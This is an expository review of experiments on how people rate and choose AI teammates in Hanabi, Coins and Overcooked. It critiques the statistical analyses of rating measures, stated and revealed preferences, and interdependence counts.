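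The study tested only one program of each kind, so it can't show that people prefer written rules to learned behaviour in general. SmartBot's rules might be unusually easy to understand. Separate training runs of Other-Play produced models with different conventions, and players met only one of these models. Siu, Peña and colleagues later ran a much larger experiment, with 241 people, to look for measurable properties of AI partners that go with players' preferences (*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, 2025).

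## Hanabi in 2025: which behaviours predict a good rating

The 2021 experiment showed that players preferred SmartBot to Other-Play, but not which of SmartBot's behaviours they liked. In 2025, Siu and colleagues studied this with 241 people and eight AI partners. They wanted to find measures, calculated from games between programs, that predict how people will rate a partner. A program in training plays far more games than people could judge, so such measures could stand in for their ratings.

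### Eight partners, two per player

Siu and colleagues gathered publicly available Hanabi programs and had each one play 125 two-player games with each of the others. They then chose eight for the tests with people, aiming for a wide spread on the measures.

Three of the eight agents follow written rules. SmartBot is the program from 2021. HolmesBot, by the same programmer, infers more about its own hand and will sacrifice the team's lives. RandomBot picks legal moves at random, and the researchers included it as an extreme case. The other five, trained by reinforcement learning, are Other-Play, Any-Play (which rewards varied behaviour during training) and three levels of off-belief learning (OBL).

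*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) explains that an OBL program interprets its partner's past moves as if a fixed program had made them. For OBL1, that program moves at random, so a hint means little more than what it literally states. OBL2 reads past moves as if OBL1 had made them, OBL3 as if OBL2 had, and so on. As a result, the levels play quite differently. Fukushima and colleagues ran 1,000 self-play games per level and calculated how often the played cards should have failed on a literal reading of the hints. For OBL1, the expected failure rate was 7.8% and the actual rate was 6.3%. For OBL4, the expected rate was 22.3% but the actual rate was only 2.5%. OBL4 plays cards that look risky on a literal reading and is nearly always right, as Ben was with his red 1.

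In the test with people, each player played four online games with each of two randomly drawn partners. Higher scores earned players more money. Siu and colleagues treated the first game with each partner as practice and left it out of the analysis. Before playing, people watched a video of the rules and answered questions about sample positions, and those who got too many wrong could not take part. Players knew their partners only as the first bot and the second bot.

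After four games with a partner, players rated statements such as "The bot and I have good teamwork" on a seven-point scale. The researchers added up six of the answers to get a teamwork rating, which they reported as ranging from 0 to 35. That range can't be quite right, because the total would run from 6 to 42 if the scale starts at one, or from 0 to 36 if it starts at zero, but the error doesn't affect the correlations. At the end, players compared their two partners directly on questions about preference, trust and understanding. Partners did about equally well whether players had met them first or second, so order seems to have mattered little.

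### Variety, coordination and obvious mistakes

Action entropy measures how varied a partner's moves are. If p(a) is the share of its moves that are of type a, then

action entropy = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

A player in two-player Hanabi has 20 types of move: play or discard any of five cards, or hint any of five colours or five numbers. A partner that always made the same move would have an entropy of 0, and one that used all 20 equally often would have an entropy of ln 20, or about 3.0. HolmesBot's entropy of 2.56 is equivalent to using about 13 types of move equally often, and OBL2's 2.82 to using about 17.

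Action-response entropy applies the same formula to pairs made up of a move by the partner and the other player's next move. A high value means that many different pairs occur in a game.

Instantaneous coordination measures how much a partner's move reveals about the move that follows it. With p(a, b) for the share of exchanges in which move a is followed by response b,

instantaneous coordination = Σ p(a, b) ln [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

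The value is 0 if the other player responds in the same way whatever the partner does. It is high if, for example, a red hint nearly always leads the other player to play their newest card and other moves seldom do. Siu and colleagues expected people to dislike very high values as well as very low ones, because a team that reacts only to the last move may be neglecting plans that take several turns.

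The remaining measures are rates of particular moves. Suppose the red 1 is on the table and hints have told the AI partner that one of its cards is a red 2, so it knows it can play the card. Playing it counts as a good play, and discarding it counts as a bad discard. If the red 2 is already on the table, playing another card that the partner knows is a red 2 counts as a bad play. Siu and colleagues call the two bad moves "dominated", meaning that any other legal move that turn would be better, whatever the other player does.

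The table gives each partner's averages from the games between programs.

| Partner | Score with a copy | Score with other programs | Action entropy | Action-response entropy | Instantaneous coordination | Bad discards | Bad plays | Good plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBL1 | 21.3 | 12.5 | 2.76 | 4.76 | 0.16 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 13.1% |
| OBL2 | 23.4 | 14.8 | 2.82 | 4.74 | 0.27 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 11.9% |
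| OBL4 | 24.2 | 13.5 | 2.80 | 4.73 | 0.33 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 10.6% |
| Other-Play | 23.9 | 16.4 | 2.74 | 4.69 | 0.36 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 10.9% |
| SmartBot | 23.3 | 10.4 | 2.73 | 4.64 | 0.37 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| Any-Play | 23.1 | 16.1 | 2.65 | 4.58 | 0.44 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| HolmesBot | 20.7 | 6.2 | 2.56 | 4.27 | 0.45 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 6.7% |
| RandomBot | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.91 | 4.11 | 0.02 | 4.1% | 0.1% | 4.5% |

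RandomBot makes the fewest bad plays because it loses quickly, before it has collected enough hints to know that a card is unplayable. HolmesBot's low rate of bad plays probably has the same cause.

### What went with a high rating

Siu and colleagues calculated how strongly each measure correlated with the teamwork rating, with and without the data for RandomBot.

| Measure | With RandomBot | Without RandomBot |
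|---|---|---|
| Team score with people | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Instantaneous coordination (fitted with a curve) | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Action-response entropy | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Action entropy | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| Bad discards | −0.45 | −0.20 |

The second column is the better guide. Nobody wants a partner that moves at random, so almost any measure on which RandomBot is extreme will correlate with the ratings. RandomBot has the most varied moves and poor ratings, so including it turns the correlation between action entropy and ratings from moderately positive to slightly negative. The original aim also carries a risk, because a program rewarded for action entropy in training could earn most of that reward by behaving like RandomBot.

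The 0.32 for action-response entropy comes from the study's appendix, while the main results table gives 0.23. Both are positive, but the difference matters when comparing measures with similar values.

OBL partners were among the best rated. In 2021, players had rated a rule-based program above a learned one, but the newer ratings show that learned partners can do better than both SmartBot and HolmesBot. Which kind players rate higher depends on the programs a researcher picks. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026), for instance, 94 people played with a rule-based partner and a learned one, and they rated the rule-based partner far higher. The learned partner had practised only with that rule-based program, which prepared it poorly for playing with people.

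Scores with other programs did not predict the ratings well. Other-Play and Any-Play had the highest such scores, but people rated the OBL partners higher and also scored more with them. Without RandomBot, the correlation between scores with other programs and ratings was not significant (p = 0.37). Siu and colleagues note that these scores depend on which programs are in the pool. Part of Other-Play's score came from games with several closely related programs, including those its developers had originally compared it with.

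Self-play scores correlated with players' ratings, but every partner except RandomBot scored between 20.7 and 24.2 with a copy of itself. Ratings of partners near the top of that range covered almost the whole scale, so a self-play score is a weak predictor of how any particular person will react.

### Is the team score really the weaker predictor?

Siu and colleagues conclude that the score people achieve with a partner predicts their preference less well than measures of variety, coordination and obvious mistakes. The correlations in the table aren't good evidence for this, because the 0.20 for score isn't comparable with the 0.30 and 0.33 for behaviour measures.

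OBL2's action entropy, 2.82, is an average over a large number of games and is the same for everyone who played with it, but each person's score with OBL2 comes from three games and depends on the shuffles and that person's skill. This noise lowers the correlation between score and rating. A fair comparison would use each partner's average score with people. The published results suggest that this average would predict ratings fairly well, because the OBL partners had higher scores and ratings than Other-Play and Any-Play.

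The study does support the narrower claim that a player's score is a weak predictor of whether they liked their partner. A correlation of 0.20 means that score accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. The correlations in the 2021 experiment were also weak.

Instantaneous coordination has another advantage in the comparison because the researchers fitted it with an upside-down parabola, which can follow the data more closely than the straight lines they used for the other measures. They chose a parabola because they expected ratings to peak somewhere in the middle. They report that Any-Play and HolmesBot were about as far above the preferred value as RandomBot was below it, which puts the peak at roughly 0.23. Only RandomBot and OBL1 lie below that value. The researchers obtained nearly the same curve without RandomBot, but then only OBL1 supports its rising half.

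### Many ratings, eight partners

In the study, 241 people each rated two partners, and the p values assume that the resulting 482 ratings are independent. For action entropy, the study reports a correlation of −0.086 and a p value of 0.060, which is what 482 independent ratings would give for a correlation of that size.

This overstates the evidence for a measure such as action entropy, which has only eight values, one for each partner. If another thousand people rated the same eight partners, the p values would become much smaller, but nobody would learn anything about a ninth partner. The question that matters for training is whether partners with more varied moves generally get better ratings, and eight partners provide at most eight pieces of evidence on that.

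A simple way to allow for this is to average the ratings for each partner and correlate the eight averages with the measure. With eight points, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be significant at the usual 0.05 level, and about 0.87 after a correction for ten tests. The published correlations can't be compared directly with these thresholds because they also reflect disagreement among people who played with the same partner, which averaging would remove. Some of the measures might well reach the thresholds after averaging. Siu and colleagues corrected for the number of measures they tested, but not for the number of partners. Their analysis also doesn't account for each person giving two ratings, although their 2021 models allowed for repeated answers from the same player.

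The programs' games in *The Convention Gap* show how much the choice of independent unit can matter. Seven programs made 62,479 plays, which failed 0.64 percentage points more often than the literal reading predicted. When Fukushima and colleagues treated the games as independent, the 95% interval ran from 0.49 to 0.79 points more often, which excludes zero. When they treated the programs as independent, it ran from 2.18 points more often to 0.16 points less often. They add that seven programs are too few for a reliable interval.

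Another difficulty, which more careful statistics would not solve, is that three of the behaviour measures carry almost the same information for seven of the eight partners, although their formulas differ. Without RandomBot, the order from highest to lowest action-response entropy is OBL1, OBL2, OBL4, Other-Play, SmartBot, Any-Play, HolmesBot. Sorting from lowest to highest instantaneous coordination gives the same order, and sorting by action entropy only rearranges the three OBL partners at the top.

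People may have liked the OBL partners for their varied moves, moderate coordination, rare mistakes or something nobody measured. Three of the seven partners come from OBL, so anything that sets OBL apart from the other methods will correlate with the ratings. The researchers knew their measures overlapped, but they tested each one separately because a model containing all of them gave unstable results. This was reasonable, but it means the ten correlations may all reflect one difference between partners.

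### Nine points for one per cent

When RandomBot is excluded, the fitted teamwork rating falls by 902 points for each unit increase in the frequency of bad discards. The paper states that a 1% increase in such discards "causes a 9-point drop in teamwork rating", which would be about a quarter of the range on a 35-point scale.

Without RandomBot, the fitted line falls by 9 points for each 1% increase in bad discards. No other partner made bad discards in more than 0.5% of its moves, so the line falls by at most 4.5 points over the range of the data. It can't be extended to RandomBot's rate of 4.1%, where it would predict a drop of 37 points, more than the whole scale. When the researchers included RandomBot, the slope shrank to 2.5 points per 1%.

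"Causes" is also too strong. A two-player game can't last much longer than 90 turns, even with many discards, so a partner makes at most about 45 moves per game, or 180 in four games. At a rate of 0.5%, HolmesBot would make about 0.9 bad discards in 180 moves, and its games are usually much shorter. Other-Play, at 0.1%, would make at most one for every five or six people it played with. If these rates carried over to games with people, many players saw no bad discards before giving their rating, so bad discards can hardly have been the reason for those ratings. More probably, the programs that occasionally discard badly also do other things that people dislike.

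The result for bad plays is weaker still. Without RandomBot, they showed no significant correlation with the ratings (0.06, p = 0.24). Siu and colleagues then removed HolmesBot as well, because its short games give it few chances to make such a play, and found a correlation of −0.155 and a drop of about 6.5 points per 1%. The reason is sensible, but the six remaining partners have only three different values between them: 0.8% for SmartBot and OBL1, 1.0% for OBL2 and OBL4, and 1.2% for Other-Play and Any-Play. A line through those points mostly reflects the lower ratings people gave Other-Play and Any-Play. The main text also gives a rate of bad plays below 0.5% for every partner except Other-Play, which doesn't match these figures.

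Good plays are a more promising measure, because the partners differ more in how often they make them. Without RandomBot, the rates range from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the rating rises by 0.64 points per percentage point. Including RandomBot almost doubles the slope, to 1.21. Siu and colleagues suggest that bad moves have steeper slopes partly because people react more strongly to negative events than to positive ones. This may be true, but bad moves are so rare that their slopes would be steep anyway. The same difference in ratings gives a slope twelve times as large when it is spread over half a percentage point instead of six.

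An experiment could test the causal claim directly. In 2021 the same researchers suggested a filter to stop trained programs from making obvious mistakes. One group of players could play with a filtered version of Other-Play and another group with the unfiltered version. The two versions would otherwise behave the same, so any difference in ratings would have to come from the mistakes.

### The button for questionable moves

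During the games, players could press a button to mark a partner's move as questionable. Each press links an opinion to a particular move in the log, which a rating after four games can't do.

The percentages that Siu and colleagues report for known-bad moves, 13% and 43%, are shares of all clicks, not the chance that a player marked a bad move when it happened. If a partner makes 10 bad moves and players mark 5 of them, along with 15 other moves, bad moves account for 25% of the clicks even though players marked half of them. To calculate the share of bad moves that players marked, researchers also have to count the bad moves that players did not mark.

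The shares of clicks still show that players picked out bad discards and bad plays, which together made up only about 1% of most partners' moves in the games between programs. However, even if the two shares are added together, more than four clicks in ten fell on moves that neither definition counts as bad.

Hints are a likely source of these, since players in 2021 complained about them most. A partner that has been told only that its red 2 is red doesn't yet know that the card is playable. If it then discards another card, this counts as neither a bad discard nor a missed good play, even though this situation annoyed players most.

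Logs can capture some of this if researchers look at what the human does next. Fukushima and colleagues analysed 2,040 recorded games in which 228 people played with one of three older rule-based partners. Two of these, Full and Intentional, choose hints by predicting how the human will interpret them. The third, Outer, just gives informative hints. When a person played a card immediately after a hint, the play failed 30.8% of the time if the hint came from Outer, 8.3% if it came from Intentional and 7.6% if it came from Full. Outer's hints were less useful even though they gave more literal information, ruling out more possibilities across the whole hand than the other partners' hints did.

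The analysis doesn't include players' ratings, so it can't show whether misleading hints predict a poor rating. It also needs games with people, which the 2025 study was trying to avoid. But a failed play after a hint matches players' complaints much more closely than the variety of a partner's moves does, and researchers who already have logs and ratings from the same games could check the connection without collecting more data.

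### SmartBot and Other-Play again

Players clearly preferred SmartBot to Other-Play in 2021 but rated the two similarly in 2025. Siu and colleagues call these results consistent, but that depends on which of the 2021 results is compared with the 2025 ratings.

The clear preference in 2021 came from the final questions. In the ratings after each game, novices rated the two partners about the same, while the experienced players, 19 of the 29, rated Other-Play lower. In 2025, only 93 of 241 people rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or more, and many chose 1. Siu and colleagues' earlier results suggest that a group with so many beginners would give similar average ratings.

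The newer design is also less able to detect a preference between SmartBot and Other-Play. Eight partners make 28 possible pairs, so on average fewer than nine people met any given pair. The number was probably lower for this pair, because the researchers added Other-Play late and it had the fewest players. Very few of the people who rated SmartBot also played with Other-Play, so differences in how generously people rate can hide a modest gap between the two.

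HolmesBot, Other-Play and the OBL partners joined in a later round of the experiment, which may have affected SmartBot's ratings in another way. Until then the pool seems to have contained only SmartBot, Any-Play and RandomBot, so early players who met SmartBot had either RandomBot or Any-Play as their other partner. Those who had just finished four games with RandomBot may have been relieved to play with SmartBot. But that would have raised SmartBot's ratings, so it can't explain why SmartBot lost its lead over Other-Play.

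The study's descriptions of the ratings aren't fully consistent either. According to its appendix, Other-Play and Any-Play had markedly lower ratings than the other partners. That would put Other-Play below SmartBot, which is closer to the 2021 result.

The two experiments are therefore compatible, but the second doesn't confirm the first. The average ratings from mostly inexperienced players could be similar because experts dislike Other-Play and beginners don't mind it, or because the 2021 preference was peculiar to 29 people and one trained model. Siu and colleagues recorded every player's familiarity with the game and mention that later analyses could use it. Splitting the ratings of SmartBot and Other-Play by familiarity would directly test the first explanation, but so few people played with Other-Play that only a large difference would show.

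## Letting players choose or steer their partner

All the ratings and rankings described so far are stated preferences. Players say which partner they like, but their answers have no consequences. A revealed preference is one that researchers infer from a choice with consequences, such as whom a person plays with next.

Studies still usually ask players what they think of their partners. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people ranked three Overcooked partners after finishing all their rounds, so the ranking couldn't affect whom they played with. The ratings in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* didn't affect whom people played with either. When their answers have no consequences for them, people may give the ones they think the researchers want, a problem known as experimenter demand.

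### Coins that belong to someone else

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) used a game called Coins in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* to find out whether people's choices match their answers. Two players of different colours walk around a small room where coins in either player's colour appear at random. Picking up any coin earns one point, but if it is the other player's colour, that player loses two points. Each player always gains by taking the nearest coin, but the pair does best if both stick to their own colour, so the game isn't purely cooperative, unlike Overcooked and Hanabi.

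The researchers trained four AI partners by self-play. Two learned to maximise their own points and took every coin they could reach. The other two learned to value both players' points equally and mostly left coins of the other colour alone. One partner of each kind played steadily, and the other had half its moves replaced at random, which made it clumsy.

In the first experiment, 101 people recruited through Prolific played 12 one-minute rounds, three with each partner, and earned ten cents per point. After each round, they rated from 1 to 5 how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent the partner was. The average of the first two ratings measures warmth, meaning how well the partner's aims seem to fit the player's own. The average of the other two measures competence, meaning how effectively the partner seems to pursue its aims. After every second round, players also compared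 the last two partners on a five-point scale, as in the Fictitious Co-Play study.

Players gave the considerate partners an average of 3.52 for warmth and the selfish ones 1.75. Competence ratings differed less, with 3.53 for steady partners and 3.00 for clumsy ones. One player wrote of a selfish partner, "I felt anger and hatred towards this green character." Another felt bad because a considerate partner was "too nice".

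### Warmth, competence and points

McKee and colleagues then tested how well these impressions predicted preferences. Their model has the form

log-odds of preferring A to B = b₀ + b₁(warmth of A − warmth of B) + b₂(competence of A − competence of B)

They compared it with two other models, one using only the difference in the player's score and the other using only which two partners the player had met. In the table, R² is roughly the share of variation a model explains. AIC measures how badly a model fits, with a penalty for extra terms, so lower is better. Values of either measure can be compared only within a column.

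| Model based on | Stated preference, original points (101 people) | Stated preference, raised points (99 people) | Real choice (301 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's score | R² 0.363, AIC 1697 | R² 0.214, AIC 2049 | R² 0.101, AIC 391 |
| Which partners the player met | R² 0.362, AIC 1662 | R² 0.403, AIC 1609 | R² 0.188, AIC 373 |
| Warmth and competence | R² 0.436, AIC 1611 | R² 0.499, AIC 1510 | R² 0.243, AIC 358 |

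Players' impressions of their partners predicted their preferences best every time, and warmth contributed most. On the original rating scale, one extra point of warmth multiplied the odds of preferring a partner by 2.23. For a player with no preference, that moves the prediction from 0.50 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, most of the way to "prefer". Score also mattered when McKee and colleagues put all three measures into one model. A difference of one standard deviation multiplied the odds by 3.02 for warmth, 2.13 for score and 0.85 for competence.

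The comparison is somewhat biased against the score. A player who decides that a partner is unpleasant can express this twice within a few seconds, once as a low warmth rating and once as a preference for the other partner. The score comes from the log, and players never saw a running total, only the three most recent coin pickups. The model based on partners' identities avoids this problem because it doesn't use players' opinions. It predicted preferences about as well as the score did in the experiment with the original points, and clearly better in the other two, so something about the partners besides the points they brought affected preferences.

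More surprisingly, players tended to prefer partners they considered less competent. Each extra point of perceived competence multiplied the odds of a partner being preferred by 0.78, and people preferred the clumsy selfish partner to the steady selfish one. This makes sense in Coins, where a clumsy selfish partner takes fewer of your coins. Players also rated the selfish partners as slightly more competent than the considerate ones (3.42 against 3.10). McKee, Bai and Fiske (2024), in a later journal version with the same title, suggest that the instructions may have made the game seem competitive, so that selfishness looked like skill, and that the result may be peculiar to the programs they tested. The preference in Coins gives no reason to expect that people would like an incompetent partner in Overcooked, where clumsiness only reduces how much soup the team makes.

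### Raising the points

In the second experiment, McKee and colleagues added two points to every outcome so that players wouldn't lose points in the later test of real choices, because people react more strongly to losses than to gains. Players now earned three points for taking any coin. The other player got two points if the coin was the taker's own colour and nothing if it wasn't.

They write that this preserves the conflict between the players, but it also changes that conflict. Under the original rules, a partner that took your coin left you two points worse off than if nobody had picked it up. Under the new rules, you lose only the chance to pick it up yourself. The new rules also add two points to each player's score for every coin that either player collects, so scores depend more on how many coins happened to appear. Both changes may help explain why the score predicted preferences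 much less well in this experiment. But players' impressions hardly changed. They rated the considerate partners 3.48 for warmth and the selfish ones 1.79, even though the selfish ones could no longer take points away from them.

### Another round, together or alone

The third experiment, with 301 new people, measured revealed preference. Each person played one round with one partner and rated that partner on the same four traits. They then learned that there would be one more round, chose whether to play it with the same partner or alone, and played it that way. Each person met only one partner because, with several, the order of the partners or fatigue might have influenced the choice.

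An extra point of warmth multiplied the odds of keeping the partner by 2.10, which would raise a 50% chance to 68%. An extra point of score multiplied the odds by 1.06, so ten more points would raise a 50% chance to about 64%. Perceived competence made no significant difference (p = 0.88), even when the model included the score (p = 0.44). Warmth and score both remained significant in that model. McKee and colleagues reported in the 2022 paper that competence did matter in that model, but corrected this in the journal version.

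All three models explained less of the variation in real choices than in stated preferences. This doesn't show that choices are harder to predict, because the two kinds of experiment used different versions of R², and players who chose after one round had less experience to go on than those who made repeated comparisons.

McKee and colleagues conclude that stated and revealed preferences correspond closely, so asking people which partner they prefer is an easy and reasonable substitute for letting them choose. The results support this for groups, since the same kinds of partners were popular under both methods. But no participant both stated a preference and made a choice. To find out whether individuals act on what they say, researchers would have to ask people which partner they prefer and later let the same people choose. The ratings may also have influenced the choice, since someone who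 has just rated a partner as cold might feel inconsistent asking for another round with it.

### What playing alone would have paid

A player's choice of partner tells a researcher about liking only if the researcher knows what else depended on the choice. Under the raised points, a coin earns you three points if you pick it up and at most two if your partner does. A partner can therefore increase your pay only by collecting coins that you would have missed.

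The published figures allow a rough estimate of the difference. Raising the points increased the average score by 27.3 per round, and each collected coin adds two points, so the two players together collected about 14 coins. If each takes seven, a person with a considerate partner that takes only its own colour earns 7 × 3 + 7 × 2 = 35 points. With a selfish partner that takes both colours equally, the person earns 7 × 3 + 3.5 × 2 = 28. Someone who collected all 14 coins alone would earn 42, and collecting 12 would earn 36, still more than with the considerate partner.

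Playing alone probably earned people at least as much as keeping even the most considerate partner. Keeping a partner would have been strong evidence of liking it if people had known they were giving up money to do so. But they saw no score and had played alone only in a short tutorial in a much smaller room, so some may have kept a considerate partner because they thought it would earn them more. The sums were also small, since the gap between 42 and 28 points was worth 28 cents at the second experiment's rate of two cents per point.

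### A partner with two switches

In Coins, people could only keep a partner or leave it. McDonald and Gonzalez let people change how an Overcooked partner behaved. Their training method, Behavior Shaping, gives a program extra rewards for its own work, on top of the point that both cooks get for each delivered soup:

reward = soups delivered by either cook + w₁ × own deliveries + w₂ × own onions put in a pot + w₃ × own soups plated

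The three weights change at random from round to round in training, and the program receives them as input, so it learns a different way of cooking for each combination. If w₁ is −1, for instance, the penalty for delivering a soup cancels the point it earns, so the program does better to leave deliveries to the other cook. In Hidden-Utility Self-Play, by contrast, the random weights applied to the practice partners, and the final AI partner didn't receive them.

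After training, a person can set the weights. McDonald and Gonzalez gave players two controls, one for onions and one for both plating and delivering. Each had three settings: discourage (−1), neutral (0) and encourage (+1).

The 116 players, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, earned a bonus for each dish. Each person played on two of the five standard layouts, with ten rounds on each. Three rounds were with a controllable partner, whose settings the player chose before each round. Three were with a fixed partner, whose random settings the player could see but not change, and three were with a hidden partner, whose random settings the player couldn't see. For the tenth round, players chose which of the three types of partner they wanted.

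### Seeing the settings and choosing them

After each of the first nine rounds, players rated how predictable, effective and enjoyable their partner was on a 21-step scale. The table shows how much each rating differed from that of the hidden partner, after allowing for the score, layout and settings. The last row gives the effect of delivering one more soup.

| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
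|---|---|---|---|
| Settings visible but fixed | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Settings chosen by the player | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| One more soup | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

Seeing the settings made the partner more predictable but not clearly more enjoyable. Choosing them raised enjoyment by 1.39 steps on a 21-step scale, about as much as players' ratings rose with one extra soup. The effect is modest, but it suggests that some players would accept a slightly lower score in return for control.

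Players also rated whether the controllable and fixed partners followed their settings. Each extra point on that scale went with an enjoyment rating 0.57 points higher for the fixed partner and 0.73 points higher for the controllable one. McDonald and Gonzalez conclude that people mind a partner's deviations more when they chose the settings themselves, though this again relies on using one of the players' opinions to predict another.

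It isn't clear that control itself caused the higher ratings. A player who likes delivering soup can tell the partner to concentrate on onions, while a randomly set partner may compete for the same job. People may have liked the resulting division of work and not cared who arranged it. Researchers could test this by asking players for their ideal settings in advance, then giving everyone those settings but telling half that the computer had picked them.

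### The tenth round

On every layout, the researchers' model predicts that most players would choose the controllable partner for the last round, even after adjusting for the score with each partner and the fixed partner's settings. The choice could affect players' pay, because they played that round with the partner they picked and earned money for each soup.

But the controllable partner had a built-in advantage, because a player could give it the same settings as the fixed partner, or any others, and lost only the moment it took to set the controls. Someone who didn't care about control might still choose it to try a new combination of settings. Adjusting for past scores doesn't remove this attraction, because the player may expect to do better with settings they haven't used yet. Deducting a few points for using the controls, say the value of one soup, would show how many players wanted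 them enough to accept the loss.

McDonald and Gonzalez report scores for each combination of settings, but not average scores for the three kinds of partner. On Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Cramped Room, players tended to encourage one job and discourage the other in the final round, although other settings scored as well or better. On Counter Circuit, players were divided between two combinations, both of which scored below the best one. On Forced Coordination, where the AI partner has to do all these jobs itself, the vast majority of players encouraged all of them.

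The researchers take the pattern on the first three layouts as some evidence that people value a predictable partner more than extra soup. That is possible, but the players may not have known that their choice would produce less soup. There are nine combinations, and each person had tried at most three of them with the controllable partner on that layout. Splitting the work is a sensible guess for someone who hasn't seen the average scores. The evidence would be much stronger if players had seen those averages and still chosen a lower-scoring combination.

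### Keeping a partner for the money

Letting players choose their partner has some advantages over giving them a questionnaire. A choice takes one click and goes straight into the log, and a careless one can leave the player with a dull or badly paid round. But people choose a partner for several reasons at once.

Suppose a player earns 10 cents per soup and has played with two AI partners. Partner A is pleasant to play with, while partner B is fast but keeps pushing in front. The player would pay 5 cents to play a round with A and 20 cents to avoid a round with B.

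| Option | Soups | Pay | Value of the company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner A | 6 | 60 cents | +5 cents | 65 cents |
| Partner B | 9 | 90 cents | −20 cents | 70 cents |
| Playing alone | 4 | 40 cents | 0 | 40 cents |

The player dislikes partner B but chooses it over partner A because the extra soups are worth more to them than the annoyance. If the alternative is playing alone, the player keeps either partner, so a researcher would record the same choice for both. With a flat fee for the next round, the choice depends only on whether the player enjoys playing with the partner, so they would keep A and leave B.

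Researchers can also measure the dislike by offering a growing bonus for playing alone. This player would leave B once the bonus passed 30 cents. B's extra soups are worth 50 cents compared with playing alone, so the player must value avoiding B at 20 cents. This only works if players have a good idea of what each option will earn, and the players of Coins did not.

A choice without consequences avoids the problem of pay, but it is then a stated preference again. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), people caught moving targets with AI partners for a team score. Each person played with two of five rule-based partners and had to say which one they preferred, but both partners returned for the next part of the experiment regardless of the answer. One partner ignored the human's intentions completely. When targets were scarce, teams with this partner had the highest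 average score, but players chose it in only 20% of its pairings. When targets were plentiful, they chose it in 23%.

Neither the human's score nor the partner's had a noteworthy effect on these choices. Siu and colleagues similarly found only a weak link between score and rating in Hanabi. Players preferred partners whose scores were closer to their own. When targets were scarce, they also avoided partners that caught targets the players were already chasing. The partner that ignored the human player did badly on both counts, since it scored the most itself and left its human partners with their lowest scores.

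These players could reject the high-scoring partner without losing any points. If their answer had decided who they played with next, and their pay had depended on the team score, more of them might have kept that partner.

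## Measuring who helps whom from the log

In the moving-targets game, the partner that ignored its human teammates produced the highest team score when targets were scarce. Overcooked teams can also score well without cooperating if each cook makes separate soups or one cook does nearly everything. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) objects to researchers treating high scores as evidence of cooperation, and proposes searching the behaviour log for moments when one player uses something the other has done.

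How much we can learn about cooperation from a score depends on the kitchen. *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning* (Zhang and Kambhampati, 2014) distinguishes problems that require several agents from problems that one agent can solve alone. Forced Coordination requires two cooks, because one has to pass every onion and dish over a counter to the other. In Counter Circuit, one cook can do every job alone, and passing onions across the central counter only saves walking.

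### Turning moves into facts

The method uses STRIPS, a 1971 notation for planning problems. STRIPS describes the world as a list of facts, such as "the counter is empty", and each action with three lists: the facts that must be true beforehand (its preconditions), the facts it makes true, and the facts it makes false. Biswas and colleagues' software converts each round into this form, including every interaction with an object, such as picking up a dish or scooping soup from a pot, but not the walking in between.

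Suppose a human in Counter Circuit passes an onion to the AI partner.

| Action | Must be true beforehand | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human puts an onion on the counter | The human holds the onion; the counter is empty | The onion is on the counter; the human's hands are empty | The human holds the onion; the counter is empty |
| The AI partner picks it up | The onion is on the counter; the partner's hands are empty | The partner holds the onion; the counter is empty | The onion is on the counter; the partner's hands are empty |
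| The AI partner puts it in the pot | The partner holds the onion; the pot has room | The onion is in the pot; the partner's hands are empty | The partner holds the onion |

The human's action puts the onion on the counter, and the AI partner can't pick it up unless it is there. Biswas and colleagues call such a pair of actions an interdependence. The human is the giver and the AI partner is the receiver. The second and third actions are also connected, but they don't count as an interdependence because the same player carried out both.

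In symbols, the giver's action g and the receiver's later action r form an interdependence if

add(g) ⊆ pre(r)

where add(g) is the set of facts that g makes true and pre(r) is the set of preconditions of r. Read literally, this is too strict. The human's action also empties the human's hands, which the AI partner doesn't need, so the pair in the table would fail. The algorithm in the extended version of the paper uses a looser test, which checks whether a precondition of the later action matches any effect of the other player's earlier ones.

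### Onions that don't count

An interdependence is constructive if it is both goal-reaching and non-looping. It is goal-reaching if the object ends up as part of the goal, here a served soup. It is non-looping if the giver doesn't get the object back in the same state and the receiver hadn't already held it in that state. The onion in the table therefore counts if the team later serves the soup it went into.

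Suppose the AI partner picks up the onion, puts it down on another counter and leaves it there for the rest of the round. This is still an interdependence, because the partner used what the human did, but it is non-constructive. An onion in a soup that is still cooking when time runs out also fails the first condition. If the AI partner hands the onion straight back, the pair fails the second.

If the AI partner never touches the onion, there is no interdependence. To capture this case, Biswas and colleagues count trigger actions, which could supply what the other player needs, such as putting an onion on the counter. They report the percentage of triggered interdependencies that the AI partner did not take up. They also report the interdependencies the human triggered as a percentage, but the denominator is unclear. The caption refers to interdependencies, while the symbol seems to refer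 to all the player's subtasks.

### Four partners in two kitchens

Biswas and colleagues tested partners trained with FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE on Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination. They recruited 36 students, five for a pilot and 31 for the final study. Nearly two thirds of the 36 had never played Overcooked. According to the extended version, each student played 16 rounds with AI partners and filled in a short questionnaire after each one. The table shows the averages per round.

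| | COLE | MEP | HSP | FCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Counter Circuit** | | | | |
| Team score | 76.2 | 50.0 | 41.1 | 22.6 |
| Constructive interdependencies | 1.89 | 0.92 | 1.38 | 0.97 |
| Non-constructive interdependencies | 6.29 | 1.28 | 2.13 | 0.87 |
| Human's triggers not taken up | 70% | 82% | 81% | 98% |
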